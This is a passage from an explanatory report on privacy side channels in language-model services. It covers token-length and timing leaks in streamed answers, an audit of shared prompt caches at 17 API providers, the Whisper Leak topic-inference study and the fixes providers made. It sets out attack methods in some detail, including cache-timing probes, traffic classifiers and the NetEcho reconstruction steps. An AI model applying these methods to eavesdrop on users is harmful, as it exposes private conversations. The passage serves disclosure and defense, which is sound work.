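A rough calculation shows the size of this overhead. Suppose a model writes a 300-token answer at 50 tokens per second, and each token averages 4.5 characters, close to the figure McDonald and Bar Or use. Suppose also that each message has the same average padding and the same 91 bytes of other data as in Cloudflare's example. The waiting times exclude the time the model needs to process the prompt.

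| Method | Messages | Data sent | Wait for the first text | What an eavesdropper can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens, no padding | 300 | 29 kilobytes | 0.02 seconds | Length and timing of every token |
| Single tokens, random padding | 300 | 37 kilobytes | 0.02 seconds | Number and timing of tokens |
| Groups of five tokens | 60 | 7 kilobytes | 0.1 seconds | Length and timing of every group |
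| Whole answer at once | 1 | 1.4 kilobytes | 6 seconds | Total length and total time |

Padding increases the data sent by a little over a quarter, which is a small amount for a text service. Some providers were already sending far more than necessary. ChatGPT, for example, repeated the whole answer so far in every message. For this 300-token answer, the repeated text alone would come to about 200 kilobytes, more than five times the size of the padded version.

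The calculation suggests that whole answers use less bandwidth, not more as Weiss and colleagues expected, because a single message needs its 91 bytes of other data only once. The real drawback is the delay. In this example the user looks at an empty screen for six seconds, and a longer answer would take proportionally longer.

Grouping falls between the two. A group of five tokens delays the text by a tenth of a second, which few users would notice, while a group of 50 would make it appear in one-second jumps. But small groups give limited protection. The researchers still inferred the topic of 18% of openings when they tested OpenAI's API, which already sent tokens in pairs.

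McDonald and Bar Or estimated in 2025 that Claude 3 Haiku sent about 6 tokens per message and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 18. They think the companies probably grouped tokens to send fewer messages or update the screen less often, and that any privacy benefit was a side effect.

These drawbacks help explain why Cloudflare and OpenAI chose padding, which keeps streaming fast and doesn't change how the answer looks.

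### What padding leaves visible

In Cloudflare's padded example, seven tokens still produce seven messages, so an eavesdropper can count the messages and measure the time between them. An answer that arrives in 300 messages has about 300 tokens, or roughly 1,350 characters, however much padding each message contains.

Sometimes the number of tokens is itself sensitive. *Time Will Tell* (2024), a study of translation models and other systems, found that the count can reveal the language of a translation. Tower, one of the models it tested, needs about twice as many tokens for Korean as for other languages. A provider could hide the difference by delaying every translation until the slowest would have finished, but this would reduce performance by 93% on average for Tower and by around 13% for models with more even token counts.

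Counting tokens reveals more when a model produces several at once, as with speculative decoding and similar methods, because the size of each burst then depends on the content. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this reveals by asking questions on ten medical and ten legal topics and training a program to recognize the topic from the traffic. A random guess within either field would be right about 10% of the time.

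| Service | Questions | Topic identified from token lengths and counts | Topic identified from counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek website | Medical | 98% | 73% |
| DeepSeek website | Legal | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4o API | Medical | 73% | 11% |
| GPT-4o API | Legal | 81% | 10% |

The last column shows roughly how well the attack would work against padded answers, since Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that padding reduced their results to the level of counts alone. Padding would defeat this method almost completely on GPT-4o. On DeepSeek, whose model often produces two or three tokens together, the attacker would still identify most of the topics. Padding's effectiveness therefore depends on how the provider speeds up its model.

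Padding each token to a larger size does not hide how many tokens a message contains. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) tested a defense that padded every token to 1,024 bytes. All tokens then looked the same, but a message with three tokens was still three times as large as a message with one, and the attack continued to work. Hiding the number of tokens as well would require padding every message to the largest possible size, which could increase the amount of data more than 200-fold.

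Padding also leaves the timing unchanged. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded encrypted answers from several models and found that the gaps between packets varied with the kind of request, even for the same model. They could not separate the model's effect on the timing from that of the server and network, but an eavesdropper can use the pattern without knowing its cause.

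Padding has worked better against the attack it was meant to stop, reconstructing conversations, than against inferring their topics. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes the padding and grouping used by major providers as "largely effective" against existing reconstruction methods. McDonald and Bar Or found the same year that padded answers could still leak a conversation's topic.

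## October 2024 to 2025: an outside audit of shared prompt caches

Until the autumn of 2024, customers of an AI service often could not tell who else shared its prompt cache. Anthropic had released prompt caching in August, and OpenAI followed on October 1. Other companies might have been caching prompts without announcing it. Researchers at Stanford University checked by timing the services' replies.

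Gu, Li and colleagues detected caching at eight of 17 providers, according to *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, an early version of the study written as a senior project. At seven of the eight, any customer could detect prompts that strangers had sent. The researchers told the providers in October 2024 and published their paper in February 2025.

### How the audit worked

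The researchers played both the victim and the attacker, so they never probed a real customer's prompts. The victim's account sent a provider a 5,000-token prompt, in some tests up to 25 times in a row, to get it cached. The attacker's account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens and a different ending, and the researchers recorded the time to first token. For comparison, they timed prompts of the same length that nobody had sent before.

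Every prompt consisted of random letters separated by spaces, such as "m x N j R". Each letter counts as one token, which let the researchers control the length exactly. Random letters also made it very unlikely that another customer had already sent a prompt with the same beginning.

The prompts began the same way but ended differently, so a fast reply pointed to reuse of the computation for the shared beginning. It could not have come from a store of finished answers, which would help only when somebody repeated a prompt word for word.

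The audit had four stages:

1. One account sent the same prompt repeatedly.
2. One account sent prompts with the same beginning and different endings.
3. Two accounts in the same organization sent such prompts.
4. Two accounts in different organizations sent them.

The researchers moved to the next stage only if they had detected caching in the previous one. They skipped the third stage if a provider had no organization accounts or they could not get access to them. From the second stage on, they started with one victim request per timing, then tried 5 and then 25 if they saw no clear difference.

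Each test used 250 timings of possibly cached prompts and 250 of fresh ones. The largest tests, with 25 victim requests before every attacker request, took 6,750 prompts each, or roughly 34 million tokens. The chat models in the audit cost between 5 and 25 cents per million input tokens, so these tests cost $1.69 to $8.44 each, which any customer with doubts about a provider could have afforded.

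### Telling a cache from chance

The researchers took the two kinds of timing in random order, so heavy load on the network or servers would tend to slow both. They compared the results with a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two sets of numbers are.

Suppose 80% of the possibly cached prompts but only 30% of the fresh ones received a reply within 0.3 seconds. The gap at that cutoff is 50 percentage points. The test computes this gap at every possible cutoff and uses the largest. It is one-sided because it counts only gaps in which the possibly cached prompts were faster, which is the effect a cache would have.

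The test then gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap this large if there were no cache. Gu and colleagues reported caching only when this probability was below 10<sup>-8</sup>, or one in 100 million. By the standard approximation, with 250 timings of each kind, the largest gap must be about 27 percentage points to meet that threshold. The researchers used a stricter threshold when they ran several tests in one stage, because each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm.

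The audit covered 22 models across the 17 providers. If every model had gone through all four stages, the probability of even one false alarm from random variation would still have been less than one in a million.

A very small probability shows that the two sets of timings differ, but not why. For example, the victim's requests might have woken an idle server and sped up the attacker's request without any cache. The results for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini make that explanation unlikely. For both models, the researchers detected sharing within an organization but not between organizations, although they sent the same kinds of requests in both stages. Both companies had documented this scope, so the audit was correct in two cases where the answer was already known.

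### Seven caches open to every customer

The table lists the services where one customer could detect another's prompts. The last column shows how many victim requests were used in the first test that passed the threshold.

| Provider | Model tested | Victim requests per timing |
|---|---|---|
| Azure (Microsoft) | text-embedding-3-small | 25 |
| Deep Infra | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5 |
| Fireworks AI | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1 |
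| Lepton AI | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5 |
| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-small | 25 |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1 |
| Replicate | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1 |

Five of the seven services ran Llama 3 models, which Meta releases for other companies to run. The researchers did not know how any provider had built its cache. A global cache may simply result from software that compares the text of prompts without checking who sent them.

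The audit relied on hundreds of timings, but a real attacker may get only one chance to test a guess, so Gu and colleagues also measured how well individual timings separated cached prompts from fresh ones. Their score, average precision, is 1 if every cached prompt gets a faster reply than every fresh one and about 0.5 if timing doesn't help distinguish them.

Most services scored around 0.8. Lepton scored lowest, at 0.70, while Perplexity scored 0.90 and Replicate 1.00. For Replicate, the researchers used the processing time its server reported, which excludes network delays. More than half of the audited services reported this time, often in an undocumented part of the response.

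With a score of 0.8, an attacker gains most from a very fast reply. The fastest replies were almost always to prompts the victim had sent, but many of the victim's other prompts got replies no faster than fresh prompts did. One likely reason is that a provider runs many servers and can send a request to one that does not hold the stored prompt. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that somebody sent the prompt, but an attacker can conclude little from a slow one.

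Detection also depended on the length of the match. Average precision was fairly high and stable for prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens and fell to chance as prompts became very short. Model size made no clear difference. On Fireworks, the researchers detected caching on models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

### Why the researchers could not read unknown prompts

Gu and colleagues could not rebuild a stranger's prompt one token at a time, although this is possible in principle. An attacker would try each possible next token and keep the one that brings the fastest reply. But there may be thousands of plausible next tokens at every step, and a single mistake ruins all later guesses because the cache matches only exact prefixes. One more matching token also saves too little time for the researchers to have detected it reliably.

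Because the attacker's own guess may enter the cache, repeating a measurement would help only if the victim sent the prompt again each time.

OpenAI's chat models were harder still to attack. The feature's launch post, OpenAI's *Prompt Caching in the API* (2024), describes a cache that matches at least 1,024 tokens and then extends the match in steps of 128. An attacker who knew the first 1,024 tokens would have to guess the next 128 all at once. Even with only two plausible choices for each token, there would be about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> combinations.

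Song and colleagues did extract prompts in a simulation in 2024, but Gu and colleagues considered that attack unlikely to work against real services. The simulated attack ran without network delays, cleared the cache between measurements, and needed an average of 234 measurements per token.

They thought attacks might be easier on standard forms with a few private details, such as the merger agreement in the earlier example. But if the private details come at the end of the form, a correct guess adds only a few tokens to the match and saves almost no time.

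An attacker also has limited time. OpenAI said at launch that it typically cleared a cached prompt after 5 to 10 minutes without use and always within an hour of the last use. Fireworks keeps prompts for at least several minutes and sometimes several hours.

### What a clean result means

The researchers did not detect caching at Amazon Bedrock, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI or Together AI, though some of them may have cached prompts undetected.

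DeepSeek had announced that it cached prompts, and its responses included the number of tokens reused from the cache. Gu and colleagues used these counts to confirm that their prompts were cached, yet they found no significant difference in response times, even when they looked for differences in either direction. If a provider had not reported such counts, the same timings would have suggested that it had no cache. The counts also let the researchers confirm DeepSeek's statement that it did not share the cache between users.

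The audit also covered only one or two models per provider, usually the cheapest recent chat model, and ran in September and early October 2024. The researchers detected no caching for GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's Azure. By October 23, according to Wenning (2024) in *Prompt caching in Azure OpenAI?*, an answer on Microsoft's support forum, the model had prompt caching on Azure by default, and customers could not turn it off. Microsoft may have added the feature after the test, or the test may have missed it.

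One author, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, where the audit detected no caching. The researchers disclosed his role and said they had tested Together the same way as the other providers and had not shared the results with it before publication.

### The OpenAI cache that leaked

In the abstract of the published paper, Gu and colleagues report global sharing at "seven API providers, including OpenAI". They did not test the ChatGPT website or show that strangers had been able to probe ChatGPT conversations. The abstract is easy to misread that way, because in a summary for general readers they use ChatGPT as their example of a service that may store prompts and describe OpenAI as its creator.

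Some later accounts also get the order of events wrong. *Prompt Cache as Covert Channel* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, says OpenAI's separation of caches by organization came after the 2024 disclosures. For chat models, OpenAI had announced that separation on the day it launched prompt caching, before the researchers reported their findings. Jaiswal (2024) wrote in *Prompt Caching 101*, a guide OpenAI published that day, that only members of the same organization could access a shared cache. The audit found that GPT-4o mini behaved as OpenAI had promised.

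Anthropic's chat models had the same protection. *Prompt caching with Claude* (2024), Anthropic's launch announcement, does not mention who shares the cache, but the company's documentation at the time of the audit did.

OpenAI's exposed cache belonged to text-embedding-3-small, an embedding model. This kind of model turns text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, rather than writing answers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so companies use embeddings to search their own documents. A search for "time off after a birth", for example, can find a policy titled "Parental leave".

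OpenAI's launch post lists only chat models as having prompt caching, so customers of the embedding model had no reason to expect a cache, let alone one shared with other customers. The list of Azure models that Wenning posted three weeks later also has no embedding models, although the researchers had found a shared cache for the same OpenAI model on Azure.

Companies may send highly sensitive text to an embedding model, such as contracts, medical notes or internal emails. An attacker with a copy of a leaked document could, in principle, have checked whether another customer had recently processed it. The risk was probably smaller than on the Llama services, because the researchers needed 25 victim requests per timing to meet their threshold, and a company building a search index usually has little reason to process the same document 25 times in a row. The threshold was very strict, so fewer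 requests may still have produced a weaker signal.

### What the timings revealed about the model's design

Gu and colleagues also concluded from the same measurements that OpenAI's embedding model is a decoder-only Transformer, a detail OpenAI had not published. A Transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and "decoder-only" means the model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it.

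Almost all chat models work this way because they generate text from left to right. An embedding model receives the whole text at once, so it can instead use an encoder, in which each token also draws on later tokens. In "she sat by the bank of the river", an encoder can use "river" when it processes "bank", but a decoder-only model cannot.

If the end of a text changes, an encoder has to recompute its values for every token, because each value depends on the whole text. In a decoder-only model, the values for the unchanged beginning stay the same, so a cache can reuse them. The researchers changed the last 250 tokens of their prompts and still got faster replies from OpenAI's embedding model. If the model is a Transformer, as they assumed, it could not have been an encoder.

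They also checked that OpenAI was not storing finished embeddings. When they changed the end of a prompt, the embedding changed too, so the model must have processed the new text. When they sent an identical prompt several times, the embeddings in the fast replies differed from most of the others by about 0.00001 in each position. The researchers suggested that OpenAI might store cached values with fewer digits to save memory. They could not explain why the embeddings in unusually slow replies also differed slightly.

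This finding mattered mainly as commercial information, since published embedding models include both encoders and decoder-only designs and OpenAI had not said which it used. It revealed nothing about customers, and the researchers did not regard it as a privacy problem. Separate caches for each customer would not have kept the design secret, because an observer could discover it by sending both prompts from one account.

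### The researchers' remedies

In the early version of the study, Gu and colleagues recommended that providers stop sharing caches between organizations. They expected this to preserve most of the savings because different customers rarely send prompts with exactly the same beginning.

tianpan.co takes a less optimistic view and argues that instructions, tool descriptions and examples repeat across millions of customer calls, so a provider cannot have both full sharing and full isolation. Neither source measures how much of this repetition occurs between different organizations. Much of it probably comes from a single company's application, which sends the same instructions with every user's question. A cache for that company's account still captures those savings. The loss would be larger where many customers use the same popular tool with the same long built-in prompt.

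Gu and colleagues initially accepted cache sharing within an organization as long as the provider told its customers about it, so that they could move sensitive work to a separate account. In the published paper, they advised providers to give each user a separate cache. This would also protect users in the same organization from each other, but providers would have to process the same long document again for each employee who asks about it.

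They also suggested that a provider could delay replies to cached prompts to match the timing of replies to fresh ones. The provider would still save computing time, but the customer would lose the extra speed. Anthropic reported at launch that caching cut the time to first token from 11.5 seconds to 2.4 for a prompt containing a 100,000-token book. If the provider hid that difference, the customer would wait about nine seconds longer for a reply to each question about the book.

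Delays alone would not be enough on services that report the number of reused tokens or charge less for them. The provider would also have to hide those figures, so customers would get neither faster responses nor a discount. This makes the remedy unattractive for companies that advertise caching as faster and cheaper. It would, however, hide information that separate caches cannot, such as the design of OpenAI's embedding model. Turning caching off would also hide that information, but the provider would lose its own savings from caching.

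An easier but partial remedy is to stop reporting the server's processing time. An attacker could still time the whole exchange, but network delays would make that measurement less reliable.

### What the providers changed

Gu and colleagues posted their paper on February 11, 2025, at least 103 days after notifying the providers, and presented it at a machine learning conference in July. In their conference summary, they say they worked with the providers to fix the leaks.

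Gu and colleagues identify only OpenAI among the five or more providers that made changes. OpenAI fixed the embedding model's cache before they published, and the fix required no action from customers. OpenAI does not appear to have announced the fix or explained whether it separated the cache by organization or removed it.

For some of the other providers, later documentation shows what customers now get, though not always when or why the company made the change.

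| Provider | What later evidence shows | Reason the provider gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fixed the embedding model's shared cache before February 2025 | None known |
| Fireworks AI | Separate cache for each account on its shared service, according to its undated guide | Preventing data leaks and timing attacks |
| Deep Infra | Separate cache for each account and model, as of 2026 | None known |
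| Azure | No sharing between subscriptions for GPT-4o and newer models, as of July 2025 | None known |
| Lepton AI, Perplexity, Replicate | Unclear | Unclear |

Fireworks was the most open about its reason. It writes in its prompt caching guide that it keeps separate caches for each account on its shared service "to prevent data leakage and timing attacks". The audit had found that all users of that service shared one cache, so Fireworks must have changed its practice after the tests. It is unclear when Fireworks added the explanation, but the mention of timing attacks suggests that the audit or similar research influenced the change.

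The separation is the default on Fireworks' shared service, but not on its dedicated deployments, where one customer rents hardware for its own use. All requests to a dedicated deployment share a cache unless the customer adds a key to separate them. Sharing is harmless if the customer uses the deployment only for its own work, but if the customer runs an application for many outside users, one of them could test guesses about another's prompts. Fireworks describes this as a "minor risk".

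Deep Infra tells customers in its prompt caching documentation that caches are separate for each model and account. The audit had found that customers shared a cache, so Deep Infra must also have changed its default after autumn 2024.

The evidence of a fix is weaker for Azure. Microsoft stated in its documentation in July 2025 that Azure subscriptions do not share prompt caches, but that description covers only GPT-4o and newer models that generate text. The audit had found the shared cache in an embedding model, so the documentation does not confirm that Microsoft fixed the leak.

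Anthropic had little reason to change anything because its cache already matched its documentation, as did the cache for OpenAI's chat models. But an organization can contain thousands of people, and if a gateway sends all its customers' requests through one account, the provider treats them as a single organization.

Jaiswal also told OpenAI's customers that caching was compatible with zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their data, because "no data is stored during the process". But the cache kept results computed from each prompt for up to an hour after they were last used, and the audit had shown that a colleague in the same organization could detect them.

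## June 2025 to 2026: a second round of stream protection

The padding that providers added in 2024 hid the length of each token, but an eavesdropper could still see when each message arrived and often how many tokens it held. By the end of 2024, two research groups had shown that this information alone could reveal what a user was asking. In June 2025, two Microsoft researchers began reporting a broader attack that used message sizes and timing together. It worked to some degree against all 28 models they tested. Four companies had protected their streams by October.

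### Easy answers arrive faster

Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check, saves the most time on predictable text. A count from 1 to 50 arrives faster than a list of random numbers, because the small model can count as well as the large one but cannot predict the large model's random numbers.

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) found signs of such shortcuts in GPT-4. The June 2023 version took as long on easy requests as on hard ones. The January 2024 preview was 10% faster on easy requests than on hard ones, and the version released that April was twice as fast on easy ones. Each new version was also easier to attack.

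The two researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, told OpenAI about the timing leak in January 2024, shortly before Weiss and colleagues reported the token-length leak. They told Anthropic in April.

In the simplest test, the eavesdropper had to decide which of two known messages a user had sent. Carlini and Nasr got this right 94.7% of the time on GPT-3.5. On the ChatGPT website, where they also used packet sizes, they could tell medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. About half the time, they could identify which of ten languages the answer was in.

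Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at first seemed much harder to attack, with a success rate of only 60%. The service sometimes sent several tokens in one packet, which obscured the timing of individual tokens. But each token was sent with about 150 bytes of other data, so the size of a packet revealed how many tokens it held. Once Carlini and Nasr accounted for the number of tokens in each packet, they could tell their two test messages apart every time.

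*When Speculation Spills Secrets*, by researchers at the University of Toronto, uses these token counts directly. The researchers ran a model on a rented server and watched its traffic from more than 1,500 miles away. They had already tried 50 medical questions, and when a user asked one of them, they identified it from packet sizes up to 77.6% of the time, but from timing only 14.4% of the time. When they simulated a busy server, accuracy from timing fell to 6.4%, while accuracy from size did not change. Size is therefore the more dependable signal, although the attack became less accurate as the model's answers varied more, falling to 24% at the most variable setting tested.

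The Toronto group attacked open-source systems but no commercial services. Neither paper reports that a company fixed the leak it describes. But Carlini and Nasr's attack on GPT-3.5 stopped working after about a month, which they attributed to a change in how OpenAI ran the model. They did not retrain the attack, so the change may have altered the timing pattern without removing the leak.

A provider can remove the timing signal by sending one token at fixed intervals, or an empty message if no token is ready. Carlini and Nasr calculated that an interval of 80 milliseconds would add less than 10% to traffic and delay each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. But that interval would cap output at 12.5 tokens a second. A service that generates 50 tokens a second would need an interval of 20 milliseconds or less to keep its speed. At 10 milliseconds, the delay almost disappeared, but traffic grew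 by 50% to 300%.

### Recognizing one subject in encrypted traffic

Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or investigated whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations about one chosen subject, whereas Weiss and colleagues had tried to reconstruct answers. McDonald and Bar Or called their attack Whisper Leak.

The researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, from "What are the penalties for money laundering under federal law?" to "Is it a no-no to launder money?", and sent each version 100 times to every model. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from the question-and-answer site Quora. They added extra spaces to make every request unique so that prompt caching wouldn't distort the timing.

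They then trained three kinds of classifier (programs that learn to sort examples) on the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted messages. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so the classifiers had to recognize wordings that were not in the training data.

A classifier of this kind scores each conversation, and the eavesdropper flags those above some cutoff. A high cutoff produces few flags, most of them correct. Lowering it catches a larger share of the target conversations, called recall, but usually reduces precision, the share of flags that are correct. McDonald and Bar Or's measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall. A classifier that ranks every target conversation above all the others scores 100%, while random guessing would score about 50% here because nearly half of the recorded conversations concerned money laundering.

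The table gives the best results for some of the models, all from before the companies made changes.

| Provider and model | Tokens per message | Sizes and timing | Sizes alone | Timing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 64.3% |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.1% | 99.0% | 67.4% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini | 1.0 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 76.7% |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 91.2% | 80.1% | 80.0% |
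| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 84.0% | 78.5% | 83.4% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.0 | 77.5% | 74.9% | 57.6% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 71.2% | 70.5% | 67.7% |

McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but their table of results has 13 models at 98.0% or more and 17 above 97%. The other 11 models scored 93.4% or lower.

For most of the 17, message sizes were enough and timing added little. On Gemini, which sent many tokens at a time, timing revealed more than size did. Results depended on the host as well as the model, with the attack scoring 98.6% against GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's own service and 93.4% on Microsoft's Azure.

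Amazon's low scores are unexplained. McDonald and Bar Or suggest that the models' design or heavier grouping of tokens might be responsible, but Nova Pro sent its tokens one at a time.

### One conversation in 10,000

Few real conversations are about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results onto traffic with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the subject. They estimated that, with no false alarms, an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of the money laundering conversations on 17 models and half of them on eight of those 17.

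These estimates of perfect precision rest on very little data. With so many innocent conversations, even a tiny rate of false alarms produces far more false flags than correct ones. On GPT-4.1 mini, for example, precision falls from 100% when the attacker catches a fifth of the targets to 10.5% when the attacker catches half. A single false alarm among about 2,300 test conversations would cause that drop.

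Even if the classifier had wrongly flagged none of the 11,716 Quora questions, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 1 in 3,900, by the usual 95% standard. In 10,000 conversations with one real target, that would mean two or three false alarms, and the attacker might well miss the target. The data are therefore compatible with anything from perfect precision to most flags being wrong. Microsoft calls the figures projections, limited by the amount and variety of the data, but still considers the attack a practical threat.

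The choice of questions also made the task easier than real surveillance. Most of the 100 versions ask whether money laundering is illegal, and the answers are probably very similar. A government looking for political dissent would face far more varied conversations. The Quora questions were a random sample, so few of them probably concerned related subjects such as tax evasion, which a classifier would find hardest to distinguish from money laundering.

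The recordings were also unusually clean. Each conversation was a single question sent straight to a provider's API from a cloud computer. Ordinary users ask follow-up questions over busy home networks, through many applications that add their own instructions to the prompt.

Some of these differences would help the attacker. McDonald and Bar Or expect longer conversations to reveal more, and an eavesdropper who saw several suspicious conversations from one person could be more confident than after seeing one. All three classifiers also kept improving as the researchers trained them on more of the roughly 121,000 conversations recorded from GPT-4o on Azure.

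### Five months of disclosure

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying companies in June 2025, with help from Microsoft's security response team. They write that they notified 28 providers, although the 28 models they tested came from only 11. They published in November, after some companies had time to deploy fixes.

| Company | Date of the fix | What the company added | Can customers turn it off? |
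|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025 | A field of random text named "obfuscation" | Yes |
| xAI | August 2025 | Not described | Unknown |
| Mistral | August 27, 2025 | A field named "p" | No setting mentioned |
| Microsoft Azure | October 2025 | A copy of OpenAI's field | Unknown |

OpenAI's and Mistral's fields work in the same way as the one Cloudflare had added to its own service in March 2024.

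OpenAI includes the field by default, according to its developer reference page *Streaming events*. A developer can leave it out by setting `include_obfuscation` to false. In its Java library documentation for the same option, *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, OpenAI writes that the field adds "a small amount of overhead" and suggests turning it off to save bandwidth if the developer trusts the network between the application and OpenAI. The people whose conversations pass over that network generally have no way of knowing whether the developer has turned it off.

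Mistral announced its change in a *Changelog* entry dated August 27 and credited Microsoft's researchers. McDonald and Bar Or, however, place the fix in September. Mistral gave no figure for the overhead but warned that the new field might break applications that expect an exact message format. Its official software for developers was unaffected, though users of another Mistral package might have to update it.

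Microsoft rated the risk as moderate and was the last of the four to finish, although its own employees had found the leak.

McDonald and Bar Or write that other providers declined to make changes, "citing various rationales", and that several never replied despite repeated attempts to reach them. They do not name these companies or explain the rationales. Seven of the 11 providers whose models they tested are missing from their list of fixes: Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Groq and Lambda. Some of the seven may have fixed the leak later, and the researchers thank "additional vendors" for their cooperation without naming them, so the list does not show that all seven refused.

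### How much the defenses help

McDonald and Bar Or measured three defenses on GPT-4o mini, which was easy to attack and hard to protect. They tested padding on Azure's real service, with and without the new field, and simulated the other two defenses by altering recorded traffic.

| Defense | Score without it | Score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | A little more data |
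| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger steps |
| Injected fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

McDonald and Bar Or found that sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most other models, and they could not explain why GPT-4o mini was an exception. But Alibaba's models already sent more than four tokens at a time, and the attack still scored about 99% against them, so a provider has to test grouping on its own service before relying on it.

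The fake packets arrive at random times and have realistic sizes, so the eavesdropper can't be sure which packets carry text. They lowered the score based on packet sizes from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 mini, but made no real difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers prefer this method to sending tokens at a fixed rate because it does not delay the answer.

McDonald and Bar Or conclude that none of the three gives complete protection. Microsoft nevertheless announced that Azure's padding had reduced the attack to a level it considers "no longer a practical risk". McDonald and Bar Or make the same judgment about padding in the paper, but warn that better attacks could change it.

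The two statements are compatible, because an attack can score well on evenly mixed data and still perform poorly when the target is rare. McDonald and Bar Or give no 10,000-to-1 projection for the padded service, but in their main experiment the attack scored 93.4% against GPT-4o mini on Azure without padding, almost the same as it later did against the padded service. At 10,000 to 1, an eavesdropper who wanted to catch a fifth of the unpadded service's targets would have had about 65 false alarms for every correct flag, a precision of 1.5%. Results like these would be of little use to a government searching a whole country's traffic.

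The eavesdropper's flags are more likely to be correct when the people being watched are likelier to discuss the subject. If one conversation in 100 in some group concerns it, 10,000 conversations would produce about 20 correct flags and 13 wrong ones at the same rate of false alarms. An investigator might well find that useful. Microsoft's judgment is therefore reasonable for mass surveillance but less so for an observer who already has a suspect, as someone watching a shared office or household network often does.

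Microsoft checked only its own service this closely. It writes that OpenAI's field reduces the attack's effectiveness "substantially", but it gives no measurements for OpenAI, Mistral or xAI.

Another result looks more encouraging for padding. Zhang and colleagues could identify topics no better than by guessing when they used only the number of tokens in each packet from GPT-4o. They did not test padding on that model, but padding would hide the token lengths that their more successful attack relied on. One likely reason for the difference is that Zhang's group had to tell apart ten medical or ten legal topics in requests of the same form, while McDonald and Bar Or had to separate one narrow question from questions about everything else. Answers to such different questions also differ in overall length and pace, which random padding does little to hide. The extra characters vary from message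 to message but average out over a long answer.

In the Toronto group's tests, the protection from padding also depended on the decoding method. Adding up to 48 random bytes to each message reduced the group's attack almost to guessing for two decoding methods. For another, which drafts tokens from a store of earlier conversations, the attack still identified 27% to 34% of the questions, against 2% by chance. The padding made the text in each message five to eight times as large, although the increase in total message size would be smaller because every message also carries other data.

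A subject is also not the most that an eavesdropper can recover from a poorly protected stream. Zhang and colleagues' attack, NetEcho, attempts to rebuild the user's question as well as the answer, in four steps:

1. The attacker uses the same application as an ordinary customer and records many conversations together with their traffic.
2. From these, the attacker picks the conversations whose traffic looks most like the victim's.
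3. A language model writes an answer that resembles the chosen examples and fits the victim's token counts and lengths, and another guesses the question behind it.
4. The attacker sends that question to the application, compares the new traffic with the victim's, and repeats the process with the better guesses.

NetEcho recovered about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations on average, by the researchers' measures. The task was easier because the questions followed fixed forms and the attacker had recorded many similar ones. Messages that a person wrote freely about a private problem would be harder to reconstruct.

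### Why streams leaked again after the 2024 fixes

In 2025, McDonald and Bar Or could still identify a conversation's subject from message sizes alone on most of the APIs they tested. Companies had known since early 2024 that message sizes revealed token lengths, and Carlini and Nasr wrote in October 2024 that all services had patched the leak.

Incomplete coverage explains much of this, since OpenAI's 2024 padding protected the ChatGPT website but not the API. Zhang and colleagues found full protection in only one of seven common ways of building an AI application, the chat websites that the largest companies run themselves. Whisper Leak tested APIs, so its results don't show that padding on those websites had failed. Mistral's changelog also fits this explanation, because it describes the new field as a defense against token-length attacks, the kind published 17 months earlier. This suggests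 that Mistral had not padded its API before.

Zhang and colleagues published in October 2025 and knew of no API padding except Cloudflare's, although OpenAI had introduced its padding field in August. Their account therefore describes OpenAI's API before the second fix.

But coverage is only part of the explanation, because Whisper Leak also uses information that the 2024 defenses were not designed to hide. Weiss and colleagues needed the length of each token to reconstruct sentences, whereas a classifier can use the overall pattern of sizes and delays, even when each message holds many tokens. This is why it scored 91.2% on Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six tokens at a time, and 92.9% on Azure after Microsoft had added padding. If every company had padded every API in 2024, the attack would have been weaker in 2025 but would still have worked in the laboratory.

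It is unclear whether any protection lapsed. In early 2024, OpenAI's API sent tokens in pairs, which made the original attack harder. Zhang and colleagues still found two tokens in 98% of the packets from GPT-4o, but McDonald and Bar Or estimated one token per message for GPT-4o mini and the other OpenAI models they tested. OpenAI may have treated its models differently or changed its practice between the two studies. The two groups also used different counting methods, with McDonald and Bar Or estimating the number of tokens from the average number of characters per token. OpenAI has not explained the difference, and neither study shows that it removed a protection on purpose.

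### Protection at Anthropic, Google and Amazon

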